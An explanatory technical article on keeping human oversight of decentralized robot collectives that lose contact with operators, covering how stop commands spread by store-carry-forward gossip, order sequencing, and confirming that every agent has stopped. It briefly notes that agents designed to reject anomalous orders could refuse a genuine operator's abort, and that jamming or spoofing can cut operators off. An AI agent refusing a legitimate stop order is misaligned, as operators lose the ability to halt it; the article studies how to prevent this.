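# Human oversight and shutdown of decentralized AI agents that lose contact with their operators

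## What does oversight mean without a coordinator or a steady link?

Decentralized AI agents are robots or computer programs that share a task and coordinate by messaging one another, without a central machine directing them. Engineers design such groups for places where it is hard to stay connected to headquarters, such as caves, the deep ocean, disaster areas, and battlefields. People remain responsible for what the agents do there. Human oversight in this setting means being able to stop the agents, limit what they may do, and learn that something has gone wrong, even though messages may take hours to arrive or never arrive.

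The problem is still open. *Swarm Robotics* (2020), a report from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), found no validated scheme for human interaction with robot swarms that was scalable, flexible and adaptive. *HECTOR* (2026), which proposes a way to coordinate and supervise robot fleets, still lists "sparse and high-level oversight" of autonomous fleets among the problems researchers have not sufficiently addressed.

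### The basic terms, in a flooded town

An agent is a robot or program that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on it without a person choosing each step. A collective is a group of agents that coordinate by exchanging messages, without a central coordinator. An operator is a person with authority to direct or stop the collective. Roboticists often call a collective a "swarm", but Kolling, Walker and colleagues (2015), in *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms*, reserve "swarm" for robots that follow local rules, each reacting to its own state and its nearby surroundings, including neighbouring robots.

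Suppose 20 ground robots are searching a flooded town for survivors, with one operator post at the edge of the town. Their radios are short-range, so a robot several streets away can't reach the post or most of the other robots. It can exchange messages only when the search happens to bring it close to the post or another robot. Each pair of robots meets once every 100 minutes on average, but the intervals vary widely. One pair may meet twice in ten minutes, while another may not meet all afternoon.

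Each meeting is a contact, a period in which two agents, or an agent and an operator, can exchange messages. Cerf, Burleigh and colleagues (2007), in *Delay-Tolerant Networking Architecture*, give the term an exact form. Their design grew out of plans for an Internet between planets, and it treats a network as a set of links whose quality changes over time. At time t a link has a capacity C(t), in bits per second, and a delay D(t), in seconds. If an agent puts B bits onto the link at time t, all of them have arrived by

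t + D(t) + B / C(t).

A contact is a period when the capacity stays above zero and both quantities are steady enough to be treated as constant. Its volume, the most data it can carry, is the capacity multiplied by the length of the contact.

Engineers call the delay latency and the capacity bandwidth, and the two constrain oversight differently. Over a slow radio link of 10,000 bits a second, a 200-byte order takes about a sixth of a second to send, while a five-megabyte photograph of whatever prompted the order takes more than an hour. An operator can therefore send a command during almost any contact, but often can't receive the evidence they would want before giving it. Links may also run one way, because an operator with a strong transmitter may reach robots whose radios are too weak to answer.

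A partition is a split of the network into parts that cannot currently reach each other. Partitions are faults on the Internet but normal in the flooded town. Cerf and colleagues list the assumptions behind Internet protocols that fail in networks like the town's, including that a path from sender to receiver exists throughout the exchange, that feedback arrives quickly enough to repair errors, and that few messages are lost. A remote off-switch that works over an ordinary network connection depends on all of these.

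### Three ways to run the same robots

Suppose a radio mast covered the whole town. A planner at the post could then track every robot's position, compute every route and send each robot its instructions. *Facultative Swarming* (Zhou and Hunt, 2026) notes that warehouses already run hundreds of robots this way. Some drone light shows are also centrally controlled, even though the drones look like a flock. In Intel's display for the 2018 Winter Olympics, according to UNIDIR, an external computer commanded all 1,218 drones, which made no decisions themselves. A centrally run fleet is easy to oversee in principle, because the machine that issues the orders has the full picture and can also issue the order to stop.

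A fleet with a local leader does its planning in the field. Scharre (2015), in *Commanding the Swarm*, describes "squad" level agents that control individual robots and take direction from controllers above them. The leader may change during a mission. In the self-organising nervous system, an architecture cited by Zhou and Hunt, robots elect temporary "brain" robots to supervise sensing and decisions for part of the swarm. An operator can stop a whole group through one robot, but has to know which robot is currently leading and be able to reach it. The arrangement is also fragile. Among software agents, according to *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Systems via Pressure Fields and Temporal Decay* (2026), the failure of a manager agent blocks every agent below it.

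A gateway robot relays messages between the operator and the other robots but, unlike a leader, assigns no tasks. Kolling and colleagues describe a swarm of 112 robots in which a gateway received new software and broadcast it to the others. *Haptic Shared Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) allows for a team in which only one robot can reach the ground station, though this increases message traffic within the team. If a gateway fails, the operator loses contact with the group, but the group can keep working.

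In a peer-to-peer collective, no robot directs another. The robots may exchange messages until they agree, by voting or by an auction in which, for example, the robot nearest to a street wins the job of searching it. Or each may simply react to what its neighbours do, as birds in a flock appear to. Scharre treats these as separate models, and the difference matters once links fail. *Designing for Doctrine*, an essay on drone swarms by the US Air Force engineer Enloe, argues that drones which depend on constant data from one another are still components of a single machine, and are at considerable risk when command links degrade. Enloe prefers drones that navigate and avoid collisions using their own sensors and rules. A group without a coordinator is therefore robust to partition only if its members can also work alone, and that ability means they will keep working when nobody can reach them.

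Groups may also move between these types. Zhou and Hunt propose robots that follow a central planner while conditions allow and fall back on local rules when they do not. The evidence so far is limited to a simulation of one trigger, an overloaded planner, with running times drawn from benchmark data. Nobody has yet given a comparable demonstration for the triggers that matter most to oversight, such as a scattered group or an absent operator. During the switch, when only some robots have changed over, the group can rely on neither the planner's guarantees nor the coherence of the local rules.

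### Why designers give up the coordinator, and what that costs

A central planner is a single point of failure and, in a conflict, a target. Zhou and Hunt note that an enemy can detect and locate the radio link between operator and robots from its emissions alone. Scharre observes that an attacker can take over a whole fleet by taking over its planner, but can cripple or hijack only parts of a swarm that has no central controller. Robots that coordinate only by watching each other send no messages that an enemy could jam.

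The rest of the case is about scale. The computing needed to find optimal teams and routes grows explosively with the size of the problem. The operator's work can grow too, and Kolling and colleagues describe this in computer scientists' notation. If each of n robots needs its own instructions, the work grows in proportion to n, written O(n). If the robots manage their own interactions, one order such as "search north of the river" serves any number of them, and the work stays constant, written O(1). If a person has to manage the interactions between robots, the work grows faster than n. The work stays constant only while the operator can treat the swarm as a single unit. Giving separate orders to separate groups increases the work again, and a partition can make this necessary even if the operator didn't want to divide the swarm.

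These gains make oversight harder. The operator no longer has a single address to send an order to, and nobody has a complete picture of the swarm. Kolling and colleagues point out that an algorithm running on the robots can work without that picture, but a remote operator needs relevant information about the swarm and has to get it over the same poor links. Behaviour that emerges from many local interactions is also harder to predict, and harder for engineers to certify in advance.

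Losing contact also changes who decides when central control resumes. In Zhou and Hunt's analysis, a planner that has given up control because of overload can call the robots back. If the robots have scattered out of range or the operator has gone, nobody can call them, so they must apply their own test, such as whether a link is present, before they rejoin. Where an enemy may have captured the command channel, Zhou and Hunt would have the robots reject orders that look anomalous. This is a sensible defence against a hijacker, but it could also lead the robots to refuse a genuine operator's order to abandon a mission halfway through, because such an order would look highly anomalous.

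An operator may be able to stop a swarm without being able to predict its behavior. Someone who cannot say which street a robot will search next may still be able to halt all 20, if the message gets through. Some people hold the stronger view that meaningful human control contradicts the very idea of a swarm because swarms are inherently unpredictable, but unpredictability alone does not prevent an operator from halting one. UNIDIR records this view alongside the opposite one, that swarms merely need new models of command.

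### Stopping, delegating and reporting

Military doctrine, as UNIDIR summarises it, separates command, which is deciding what to do, from control, which covers communicating the decision, monitoring how it is carried out and reporting the results back. Overseeing a collective of agents that is often out of reach consists of three functions.

Stopping the agents starts with a stop command, which orders them to cease the task and enter a safe state. Designers choose this state, such as standing still or returning to the post, because it does the least harm. The command has to reach every agent, because even if nineteen robots stop, a twentieth that missed the command may still be forcing its way into houses.

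Delegating authority means giving permission in advance, because the agent won't be able to ask for it later. Suppose a robot finds a locked door and signs of a person behind it. If the robot needs permission to break doors, it must already have that permission and know which doors it covers, when it expires, and on what terms the operator can revoke it.

Anomaly reports go from the agents to the operator. They may describe a fault, a robot behaving strangely, or a situation the orders did not cover. Slow reporting undermines the other oversight functions because an operator has no reason to send a stop command or withdraw a permission until they learn of the problem.

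### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on automation usually describe the human role by its place in a "loop", the process through which a system reaches a decision and acts. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), a US Army lawyer's critique of the idea, takes the common definitions from Human Rights Watch, which wrote them for weapons. With a human in the loop, the machine delivers force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself under the oversight of a person who has "the power to intervene and terminate engagements" (Human Rights Watch and IHRC, 2013). With a human out of the loop, it acts without any human input. *Principles into Practice*, a guide to the same vocabulary, adds "after-the-loop" for review once the operation is over.

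In the flooded town, a robot with a human in the loop waits at each doorway for an operator's approval. In the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), Michael Carey writes that this kind of control requires a communications link, time to decide, and an operator with attention to spare. Carey argues that the war in Ukraine has undermined all three, and that with some drones the human's role now ends when the weapon locks on, hundreds of metres from impact. The piece is a blunt opinion, though Carey acknowledges that fibre-optic drones keep a link that nobody can jam. A common fallback is to put the person "on the loop", able to veto the robot's actions without having to approve each one.

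But a veto also needs a link, in both directions. The operator has to receive the robot's report while there is still time to intervene, and the order to stop has to reach the robot before the act is over. If the link drops, a robot that must wait for approval does nothing, but one that may act unless someone objects carries on. Losing the link thus turns a human on the loop into a human out of the loop, without anyone deciding on the change. Human Rights Watch and IHRC already count some weapons that "technically have a human on the loop" as fully autonomous.

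DiNapoli's more basic objection is that the label depends on where one draws the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, and on the loop if it is keeping speed and distance. Writers do label the same arrangement differently. Enloe considers a drone that flies its route with no outside contact to have a human in the loop, because someone gave the initial orders. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general whom DiNapoli cites, regards a human who gives an initial order as out of the loop. By Enloe's usage, an operator who launched 20 robots and then lost touch with all of them is still in the loop. The label is less informative than how long a message takes in each direction and what the agents do in the meantime.

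### Four ways to lose contact

How much an operator can still do depends on why messages are not arriving on time. If the only problem is delay, every message eventually arrives. A radio signal takes minutes to reach Mars, but delay can matter over much shorter distances. Zhou and Hunt note that in a survey spread over kilometres, the round trip to a central planner can take longer than a drone has to react to a gust of wind. The operator is then correcting a situation that no longer exists. In one experiment that Kolling and colleagues review, people controlled a swarm less well as the delay grew.

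Random loss is different because some messages vanish while others get through promptly, so the sender can compensate by repeating each message. If each transmission independently has a 50% chance of failing, ten copies will all fail only about once in a thousand tries.

Long gaps can be predictable, as when a satellite drops below the horizon or a train of robots enters a tunnel of known length. Cerf and colleagues call contacts whose times are known in advance scheduled contacts. With these, silence is no cause for alarm unless it lasts longer than expected, and the operator can decide beforehand what the agents may do during it. The meetings in the flooded town are what Cerf and colleagues call opportunistic contacts, which happen without notice. A record of past meetings can turn them into predicted contacts, but the operator can still only estimate how long a message will probably take,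 not exactly when it will arrive.

Deliberate jamming defeats both scheduled contact and estimates of the odds that a message will get through. Message losses are no longer independent, so sending ten copies works no better than sending one if the jammer stays on. The adversary also chooses when to jam, which may well be when the operator most wants to intervene. In the Lieber Institute piece, Carey describes a belt on each side of the front in Ukraine, 15 to 25 kilometres deep by various estimates, where jamming routinely cuts operators off from their drones. UNIDIR adds the danger of spoofing, in which an attacker sends false messages, so that a robot may appear to have a link to its operator when it has none. Robots under threat may even be designed to switch off their radios to avoid detection.

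A robot receives no signal whether it is in a cellar, has a broken antenna, is being jammed, or relies on a satellite network that has failed, as Starlink did in 2025. Its designers have to choose how it will respond to silence before the mission starts, without knowing which of these will cause it.

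## How does a stop command reach agents that are out of contact?

If an operator decides to stop the search while most of the 20 robots are out of range, other robots can carry the order to them. A robot that passes the post receives the order, drives on, and gives a copy to each robot it meets, which then does the same. Engineers call this store-carry-forward delivery. The operator and the last robot never need a working connection between them, as long as the robots meet in the right sequence.

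In delay-tolerant networking (DTN), a node that cannot forward a packet immediately stores it until a later contact. Wyatt, Baldwin and colleagues (2025), in *Building the Solar System Internet using Disruption Tolerant Networking*, contrast this with the Internet, where a router deletes such a packet. In the DTN architecture that Cerf and colleagues designed, most nodes keep messages on disk or in flash memory, so a robot that shuts down with a flat battery and restarts an hour later can still pass on the stop order it was carrying.

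### What travels with the order

The standard format for these messages is the Bundle Protocol. *Bundle Protocol Version 7* (Burleigh, Fall and Birrane, 2022) defines its current form, a proposed Internet standard. A bundle packs a message together with the information the receiver needs to use it at once, because asking for anything missing would require another round trip. Cerf and colleagues note that uploading a file with FTP, an old Internet method for transferring files, can take as many as eight round trips before any of the file moves. In the flooded town, eight round trips could require sixteen lucky meetings. A stop order should therefore arrive complete, stating which robots it covers, what they should do on stopping and who issued it, with a digital signature that a robot can check by itself.

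The operator's computer creates the bundle and adds its own identity, the creation time and a sequence number. It addresses the bundle to an endpoint, a name that may stand for one robot or a group, so one bundle can cover all 20. The first robot to receive the bundle checks it for damage, hands the contents to its control software, and keeps the bundle to forward at later contacts. Burleigh and colleagues leave designers to decide which neighbours should get a copy.

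Copies of a bundle soon reach the same robot by several routes. The sender's identity, creation time and sequence number together identify the bundle, so a robot can recognise and ignore a copy of one it has already acted on. Robots can often avoid sending duplicates. *Performance of Opportunistic Epidemic Routing on Edge-Markovian Dynamic Graphs* (2009) describes a procedure in which two agents that meet first exchange lists of the messages they hold, and each then requests only the ones it lacks.

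Each bundle also has a lifetime, counted in milliseconds from its creation, after which nodes must delete it. Without this rule, old messages would fill the robots' memory. A robot that lacks an accurate clock can't work out a bundle's age from its creation time, so version 7 lets the bundle carry its age, and each node adds the time it held the bundle. An undetected clock error is worse, because a robot whose clock is two hours fast may delete a one-hour stop order on arrival, before acting on it.

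Two other rules can remove a stop order early. A node may give a bundle a shorter lifetime if keeping it for the full period might degrade the node's operation. Designers should exempt stop orders from this rule because they take up almost no space. A bundle may also carry a hop limit of 1 to 255 handovers, which stops messages from circulating endlessly because of a routing fault. An order to 20 robots could in principle need 20 handovers to reach the last robot, so a lower limit might keep the order from reaching it.

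When a contact is short, it matters which message goes first. Cerf and colleagues defined three priority classes, bulk, normal and expedited, but a class is only guaranteed to rank a message against others from the same source. An operator's expedited stop order may therefore have to wait behind another robot's bulk photograph. Burleigh and colleagues removed the priority markings from version 7 of the Bundle Protocol, so designers have to add their own rule that orders go first. Without that rule, a robot may start by sending its photographs and drive out of range while the stop order is still waiting.

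Even with such a rule, the Bundle Protocol does not guarantee delivery, and confirming that every robot has stopped takes a separate mechanism.

### What experience in space shows

Space agencies have used DTN more than anyone else. Burleigh's *DTN in Operational Use* (2026) dates the Deep Impact Network Experiment to 2008 and the International Space Station's move from experimental to operational use to 2016. The station's use is limited because, according to Wyatt and colleagues, DTN manages experiment data on servers but is not the protocol on the station's space links. NASA's PACE satellite, which observes the oceans and the atmosphere, went further in 2024 by using DTN to send engineering data to the ground. NASA's *Delay/Disruption Tolerant Networking* puts the total so far at more than 34 million bundles, with a 100% success rate.

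As of 2025, PACE was still using version 6 of the protocol. The Deep Space Network, NASA's antennas for distant spacecraft, has offered version 7 since mid-2024. NASA finished its DTN development project in January 2026, and DTN is now an operational service on the Deep Space Network and the Near Space Network, which serves spacecraft closer to Earth. NASA plans to have a relay orbiter that uses DTN working at Mars by 2030.

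PACE is good evidence that storing and forwarding works, but it is a single spacecraft that sends data to a few ground stations during planned passes. A stop command in the flooded town must travel the other way, from the operator to many robots, through unscheduled encounters. Wyatt and colleagues describe cases closer to this one, such as rovers exploring lava tubes beyond the range of their controllers, but these are mission studies. They also report that standards for security and network management were unfinished in 2025, and an operator sending orders through other agents would need both.

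### How fast an order spreads through chance meetings

In epidemic routing, or gossip, every agent gives a copy of the message to every agent it meets, so the message spreads like an infection. In ordinary flooding, each node rebroadcasts a message as soon as it arrives. *Controlled Epidemic-style Dissemination Middleware*, which uses rescue teams as an example, points out that flooding is unreliable when a mobile network is temporarily partitioned. In epidemic routing, each agent keeps the message in memory until it meets another agent. The paper also suggests that some messages need to reach only part of a team, such as half of the doctors. A stop command has to reach every agent, which takes much longer than reaching most of them.

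The average time follows from a short calculation. Let N be the number of robots, and suppose each pair meets at random at an average rate r, independently of every other pair. *Message Delay in MANET* makes the same assumptions about mobile networks, so its model needs only these two inputs. If k robots already have the order, N − k do not, and a meeting between any of k(N − k) pairs would inform one more. The average wait for the next such meeting is

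1 / (r k (N − k)).

*On the push&pull protocol for rumour spreading* (2014) adds up waits of this form, starting with one informed agent and ending with all of them. The sum simplifies because 1/(k(N − k)) is equal to (1/N)(1/k + 1/(N − k)). As k runs from 1 to N − 1, the 1/k terms and the 1/(N − k) terms each add up to the harmonic number H(N − 1) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N − 1). The mean time to inform everyone is therefore

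2H(N − 1) / (rN).

In the flooded town, N is 20, r is one meeting per 100 minutes, and H(19) is about 3.55. The mean time is about 35 minutes after the first robot receives the order. This does not include the wait for a robot to pass the post.

Without relaying, the first robot would have to meet each of the other 19 itself, and the mean time would be H(19)/r, or about 355 minutes. Relaying is faster by a factor of N/2, so larger groups stop sooner. With 40 robots and the same meeting rate for each pair, the mean time with relaying falls to about 21 minutes.

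The order spreads slowly at the start and the end. The first handover takes about five minutes on average, because only one robot has the order to give. Once ten robots have it, the next handover takes about one minute. The last handover takes about five minutes again, because one of the other robots has to come across the only one that still lacks the order. A typical robot receives the order after about 19 minutes, but the operator has to wait until the last robot receives it.

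The stop command can take well over 35 minutes to reach all 20 robots. The standard deviation is about ten minutes, and roughly one run in twelve takes longer than 50 minutes. *Asymptotics for Pull on the Complete Graph* (2021) cites a proof that in large groups the time varies like the sum of two independent Gumbel variables, so some runs finish much later than average.

### When meetings are not random

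Search robots divide the streets between them, so their meetings are unlikely to be random. Robots in neighbouring streets meet often, while those at opposite ends of the town hardly ever do. *Modeling Spatial and Temporal Dependencies of User Mobility in Wireless Mobile Networks* (2008) accounts for such clustering by counting informed and uninformed agents separately in each group.

Suppose a river divides the town, with ten robots on each side, and two robots on opposite banks meet only a hundredth as often as two on the same bank. The order then takes about three hours on average to reach every robot, and most of that time is spent waiting for a single meeting across the river. If the river becomes impassable and is too wide for the radios, the partition is complete and the robots on the far side never receive the order.

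The formula can be too pessimistic for dense groups. In *On the Performance Analysis of Epidemic Routing in Non-Sparse Delay Tolerant Networks*, Rashidi, Towsley and colleagues (2020) proved that the probability of a message arriving before a deadline goes through a phase transition as the density of agents rises. Below the threshold, agents have to carry the message most of the way. Above it, so many agents are within range of one another that the message can cross much of the network by radio, without waiting for pairs to meet.

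The choice of safe state also affects how fast the order spreads. The formula assumes that informed robots keep moving, but if each robot halts when it receives the order, it can inform only the robots that come past. On open ground, with robots driving in random directions at the same speed, halting cuts the meeting rate by about a fifth and raises the mean time from 35 minutes to about 45.

Returning to the post may be worse, because robots gathered in one place are little easier to run into than a single robot. The delay for those still searching then rises back towards the six hours it would take without relaying. Designers could instead have robots stop the task at once but keep driving for a while to pass on the command, if driving is safe. Either way, a stopped robot has to keep its radio on and relay the command, which a faulty or hostile robot may not do.

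### Why a stop spreads easily and an old "resume" is dangerous

A stop command suits this kind of delivery because it is short and harmless to repeat. Short messages can get through during contacts that are too brief for long ones. In the model used in *Performance of Opportunistic Epidemic Routing on Edge-Markovian Dynamic Graphs*, a message that takes two time steps to send can cross only links that last longer than two steps, while one that takes half a step can cross two links within a single step. Repeating a stop command is harmless because a stopped robot simply stays stopped, a property computer scientists call idempotence. By contrast, a robot that obeyed "move ten metres north" twice would end up in the wrong place.

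Messages in a delay-tolerant network may arrive out of order, so a robot can obey an old command after the operator has replaced it. Suppose the operator stops the robots at noon, tells them to resume at one o'clock, and stops them again at two after learning that rescue boats are entering the same streets. Some robots are still carrying copies of the order to resume. A robot that stops at half past two could receive one of these copies at three and go back to work among the boats. The operator can't recall the copies, because under version 7 of the Bundle Protocol, cancelling a transmission deletes the bundle only on the sender's own node.

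Sequence numbers solve most of this problem. The operator gives each new order a higher number, and every robot stores the highest number it has accepted and ignores any order whose number is not higher. If the noon stop is order 1, the resume is order 2 and the second stop is order 3, a robot that has accepted order 3 discards a late copy of order 2. When robots meet, they can also compare their highest numbers, and the robot with the newer order passes it to the other. The stored number has to survive a restart, or a rebooted robot would accept any old order that reached it.

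Designers need a separate number inside the message to show its order. The Bundle Protocol already puts a sequence number in each bundle, but that number is meant to tell bundles apart, and a node may reset it to zero whenever its clock advances by a millisecond.

Numbering orders is harder with two operators. One might issue order 5, a stop, and a colleague who hasn't yet received it might issue order 6, a resume. The resume would cancel the stop because it has the higher number. It is safer to require every resume to name the stop it lifts, and to let a robot restart only if it is under no other stop. If two orders have the same number, robots should obey the stop.

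Sequence numbers also cannot protect a robot that has not yet received the newest order. A robot halted by order 1 may receive an old copy of order 2, the one o'clock resume, before any copy of order 3, the two o'clock stop. It will go back to work, and nothing in its memory shows that this is wrong. Giving the resume a short lifetime limits the damage. If it expires after 30 minutes, no valid copies remain when the operator issues the second stop. However, some robots may miss the resume and stay idle until the operator sends another, which is a real drawback when people are trapped.

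The stop needs a longer lifetime. Under the random-meeting model, a stop that expired 30 minutes after the first robot received it would fail to reach all 20 robots about two times in three. With a one-hour lifetime it would fail about one time in 50, and with two hours, less than one time in a million. But in the town divided by the river, where the mean delay is about three hours, even a two-hour stop would fail more than half the time. An operator planning for partitions should therefore make the stop last for the whole mission, including any possible overrun.

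### Keeping the group connected instead

Designers can avoid these delays by restricting the robots' movements so that the network never splits. To do this, they need a measure of how close the network is to splitting. They can treat the network as a graph, with a point for each robot and a line for each working radio link, and write the graph as a grid of numbers called the Laplacian matrix. Each diagonal entry is the number of links one robot has, and each off-diagonal entry is −1 if the corresponding two robots share a link and 0 otherwise.

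The second-smallest eigenvalue of this matrix is the network's algebraic connectivity. It is positive if the network is connected and zero if it is split. It is 20 for 20 robots that are all within range of one another, but only about 0.025 for 20 robots in a line, where any broken link would split the group. Robots can estimate the value by exchanging messages with their neighbours, and avoid movements that would bring it too close to zero.

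A connected group can stop almost at once. Even in a line of 20 robots, a stop command reaches the far end in a little over three seconds if each robot takes a sixth of a second to pass it on.

Keeping every robot in contact through relays reduces the area the fleet can cover. Suppose each radio reaches 100 metres. To search a building one kilometre from the post, one robot needs nine others standing along the route as relays, which commits half of the 20-robot fleet to a single building. No robot can go more than two kilometres from the post, even if all the others only relay.

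Miyauchi (2024), in *Multi-Operator Control of Connectivity-Preserving Robot Swarms*, developed a system that keeps the number of relays low. Several operators move around a site, each with a team of robots, while other robots connect the operators and change position as they move. An operator who needs more robots can request them from another operator, and the robots travel along the network. In simulations with up to 6 operators and 144 robots, the length of the network and the number of robots maintaining it were near-optimal. In a study with 52 participants, exchanging robots reduced the energy the swarm used but slightly increased the operators' workload.

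These results show that robots can organise the relays efficiently, but each connector leaves one fewer robot to search. The operators in Miyauchi's system also move around the site, which can shorten the chains. An operator who has to stay at the edge of the town would need more relays to cover the same area.

Miyauchi designed the controllers using supervisory control theory, a mathematical method that guarantees a system will follow its specification. The guarantee covers the robots' decisions but not whether their radio links work. A wall, rising water or a jammer can cut the link between two robots even when both are in the right place. A group designed to stay connected therefore still needs store-carry-forward delivery as a fallback.

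A compromise is to let the robots roam but require each one to return to the post, or to an agreed meeting point, at fixed intervals, so that contact depends less on chance meetings. With hourly returns, a robot that kept to the schedule would wait no more than about an hour for an order. The robots would lose search time to travelling, and the operator still couldn't reach one that was trapped or whose radio had failed.

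## Can an operator know that every agent has stopped?

An operator who sends a stop order into the flooded town can't see whether it arrives. Each robot can send a message back when it stops, but that message depends on the same chance contacts as the order, so it may also be lost. Computer scientists have studied this difficulty since the 1970s through a puzzle called the Two Generals' Problem.

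### The two generals problem

Two divisions of an army hold two hills, with the enemy in the valley below. They will win if they attack at the same moment, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals have no plan yet, and neither will attack without being certain that the other will too. They can communicate only by messenger. The trip takes an hour, and the enemy may capture the messenger on the way.

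*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) shows that two generals who rely on a messenger who might not get through can never arrange a coordinated attack, even if every message happens to arrive. Suppose General A proposes an attack at dawn and the message arrives. A can't be sure that it did, so General B sends an acknowledgement. Now B can't be sure that the acknowledgement arrived, and B knows that A won't attack without it. A therefore has to acknowledge the acknowledgement, but then A can't be sure that this message arrived, and so on without end.

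The proof is by induction on the number of messages delivered. If none arrive, B has not heard of the plan, so the generals cannot attack together. Now assume that k messages are never enough, and suppose that k + 1 were. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals must attack together or not at all, the other general must attack even if that message is lost. Then k messages would have been enough, which contradicts the assumption. Under any protocol that prevents a general from attacking alone, therefore, neither general ever attacks.

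### Common knowledge and its weaker forms

Halpern and Moses explain the result through levels of knowledge. E means that everyone in a group knows some fact, E² means that everyone knows that everyone knows it, and Eᵏ repeats "everyone knows" k times. The fact is common knowledge if Eᵏ holds for every k. A guaranteed joint attack requires common knowledge, because each general has to be sure that the other will attack, sure that the other is sure, and so on. Each delivered message adds at most one level, so no finite number of messages is enough.

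Uncertain timing causes the same problem even if every message arrives. Suppose a message takes either no time or exactly ε seconds, and both sides know this. The sender must wait ε seconds to be sure the receiver has the message. The receiver can't tell whether the message came quickly or slowly, so it must wait another ε seconds to be sure that the sender is sure. Each further level of certainty takes another ε seconds. Strictly speaking, practical networks can never create new common knowledge, because their timing is never perfectly certain.

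Networks still coordinate their work because most tasks need something weaker than common knowledge. With what Halpern and Moses call ε-common knowledge, everyone learns the fact within the same interval of ε seconds. With eventual common knowledge, everyone learns it sooner or later, which is possible if every message eventually arrives. If some messages may never arrive, no protocol can guarantee that when one general attacks, the other eventually will too, though a protocol can make this very likely.

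Agents with clocks can also act at an agreed time. Suppose an operator sends an order at time t, every robot receives it within ε seconds, and no two clocks differ by more than δ seconds. The order can tell the robots to stop when their own clocks read

t + ε + δ.

By then every robot has the order. For the connected line of 20 robots, ε is a little over three seconds. If the clocks agree to within a second, the operator could schedule the stop five seconds ahead, and all the robots would stop within a second of one another.

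When messages pass only through chance meetings, delivery times have no upper limit, so there is no ε to put into the formula. Halpern and Moses prove that messages then can't guarantee that actions will fall within a fixed interval of one another. Choosing a stop time before the mission avoids the problem. If every robot leaves the post with instructions to stop at five o'clock, they will stop together, give or take the error in their clocks, without exchanging a message.

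### Why a stop needs less than an attack

The generals' problem is hard because attacking alone is disastrous. A robot that stops alone usually does no harm, so it can obey the order as soon as it arrives, without finding out what the others are doing. The operator needs every robot to stop within a known time.

Whether every robot eventually stops depends on the communication links. *Heartbeat* (Aguilera, Chen and Toueg, 1997) calls a link fair if a message that the sender repeats forever arrives infinitely many times. Suppose fair links connect the operator to every working robot, directly or through other working robots. If every robot that has the stop order keeps repeating it, every working robot will eventually stop. The assumption of fair links rules out a permanent partition, such as a river that never becomes passable.

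Fair links don't limit the delay. Gossip gives only a probability that every robot will have stopped by a given time. A lease, which is permission that expires automatically, does limit the delay, and it requires no acknowledgment.

The operator may still want confirmation, for example before sending rescue boats into the same streets. The operator has to know that each robot has stopped, but the robots don't have to know that the operator knows. One report from each robot is therefore enough, without an endless chain of acknowledgements, but missing reports are hard to interpret.

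### What silence can mean

A robot that sends no report may have stopped and be waiting for contact, may have broken down, or may be searching a cellar, unaware of the order to stop.

*Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proved that this ambiguity can keep a group from ever reaching a joint decision. Each process, which could be a robot or a program, starts with a value of 0 or 1, and all the working processes must settle on the same value. Every message arrives, but possibly after a very long delay, and the processes have no synchronised clocks, so a process can't tell whether a silent one has failed or is only slow. It may wait forever for a reply, but if it goes ahead, the silent process may still be running and have decided differently. Every protocol that rules out conflicting decisions can, with unlucky timing, run forever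 without deciding, even if at most one process can fail.

Despite this, the robots can still stop, because a robot needs no vote before it halts. But without assumptions about timing, they have no guaranteed way to agree on whether robot 14 is dead. Fischer and colleagues stressed that practical solutions remain possible if designers make realistic assumptions about timing, or accept a protocol that finishes with probability 1 rather than with certainty.

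Most systems use time-outs to detect crashes. *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, by Chandra and Toueg, studies failure detectors, components that list the processes they suspect of having crashed and may be wrong. Completeness requires a detector to suspect every crashed process eventually, and accuracy limits its mistakes about working ones. In their version of the time-out, each process regularly sends out a heartbeat message. If one process receives no heartbeat from another for a set time, it adds that process to its list of suspects. If a heartbeat arrives later, the first process removes the suspect from the list and lengthens the time-out for it.

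The right time-out depends on how the robots move. Suppose they pass on one another's heartbeats by gossip. If they meet at random, the newest heartbeat one robot holds from another is more than an hour old less than 0.2% of the time, so a one-hour time-out rarely causes a false alarm. But in the town divided by the river, more than half the time no robots from opposite banks have met in the past hour. A robot using the same time-out would then wrongly suspect every working robot on the far bank of having stopped.

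Chandra and Toueg explain that Isis, a toolkit for building fault-tolerant software, removed a working process from all its groups if its failure detector wrongly suspected that the process had crashed. This in effect forced the process to crash, making the suspicion true. The approach works if removal ends a process's influence, but a robot excluded from its group can still force open doors.

Aguilera and colleagues' detector counts the heartbeats from each neighbour and doesn't list any as suspected of failure. If robot 14's count is still rising long after the stop order but no receipt has arrived, the robot is running and may not have the order. If there is no receipt and the count has also stopped rising, the robot may be broken or out of range, and the operator can't tell whether it has stopped.

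### Collecting stop receipts

The robots can return receipts through the same gossip that spreads the order. When a robot stops, it writes a receipt giving its name, the number of the order it obeyed, the time and its safe state, and signs it with its own digital key. The order number keeps a receipt for the noon stop from being counted as one for the two o'clock stop.

Each robot keeps every receipt it has seen, and when two robots meet they merge their lists. A robot that passes the post hands over its list, and the operator checks the names against a list of the 20 robots that set out. At 100 bytes per receipt, a full list takes less than two seconds to send over a link of 10,000 bits a second.

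Agents' names are essential for knowing that every agent has stopped. Computer scientists use the term "termination detection" for discovering that a distributed process has finished. *On Detecting Termination in Cognitive Radio Networks* (2015) notes that methods for fixed networks don't carry over directly to changing ones. *Memory Lower Bounds and Impossibility Results for Anonymous Dynamic Broadcast* (2024) proves that if nodes have no names and don't know how many of them are broadcasting, no deterministic algorithm can detect that a broadcast is complete, even if the network never splits.

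*PADS* (Ambrosin, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar scheme from computer security, designed to let an inspector check that every device in a moving network is running the correct software. At a set time, each device checks itself and records the result in a list with two bits for every member, or 40 bits for 20 robots. Neighbouring devices repeatedly merge their lists, and the inspector can get the combined list from any device. If a device stays out of reach throughout, the inspector counts it as "unknown" rather than compromised. It may be asleep or out of range, or an attacker may be keeping it away to avoid detection.

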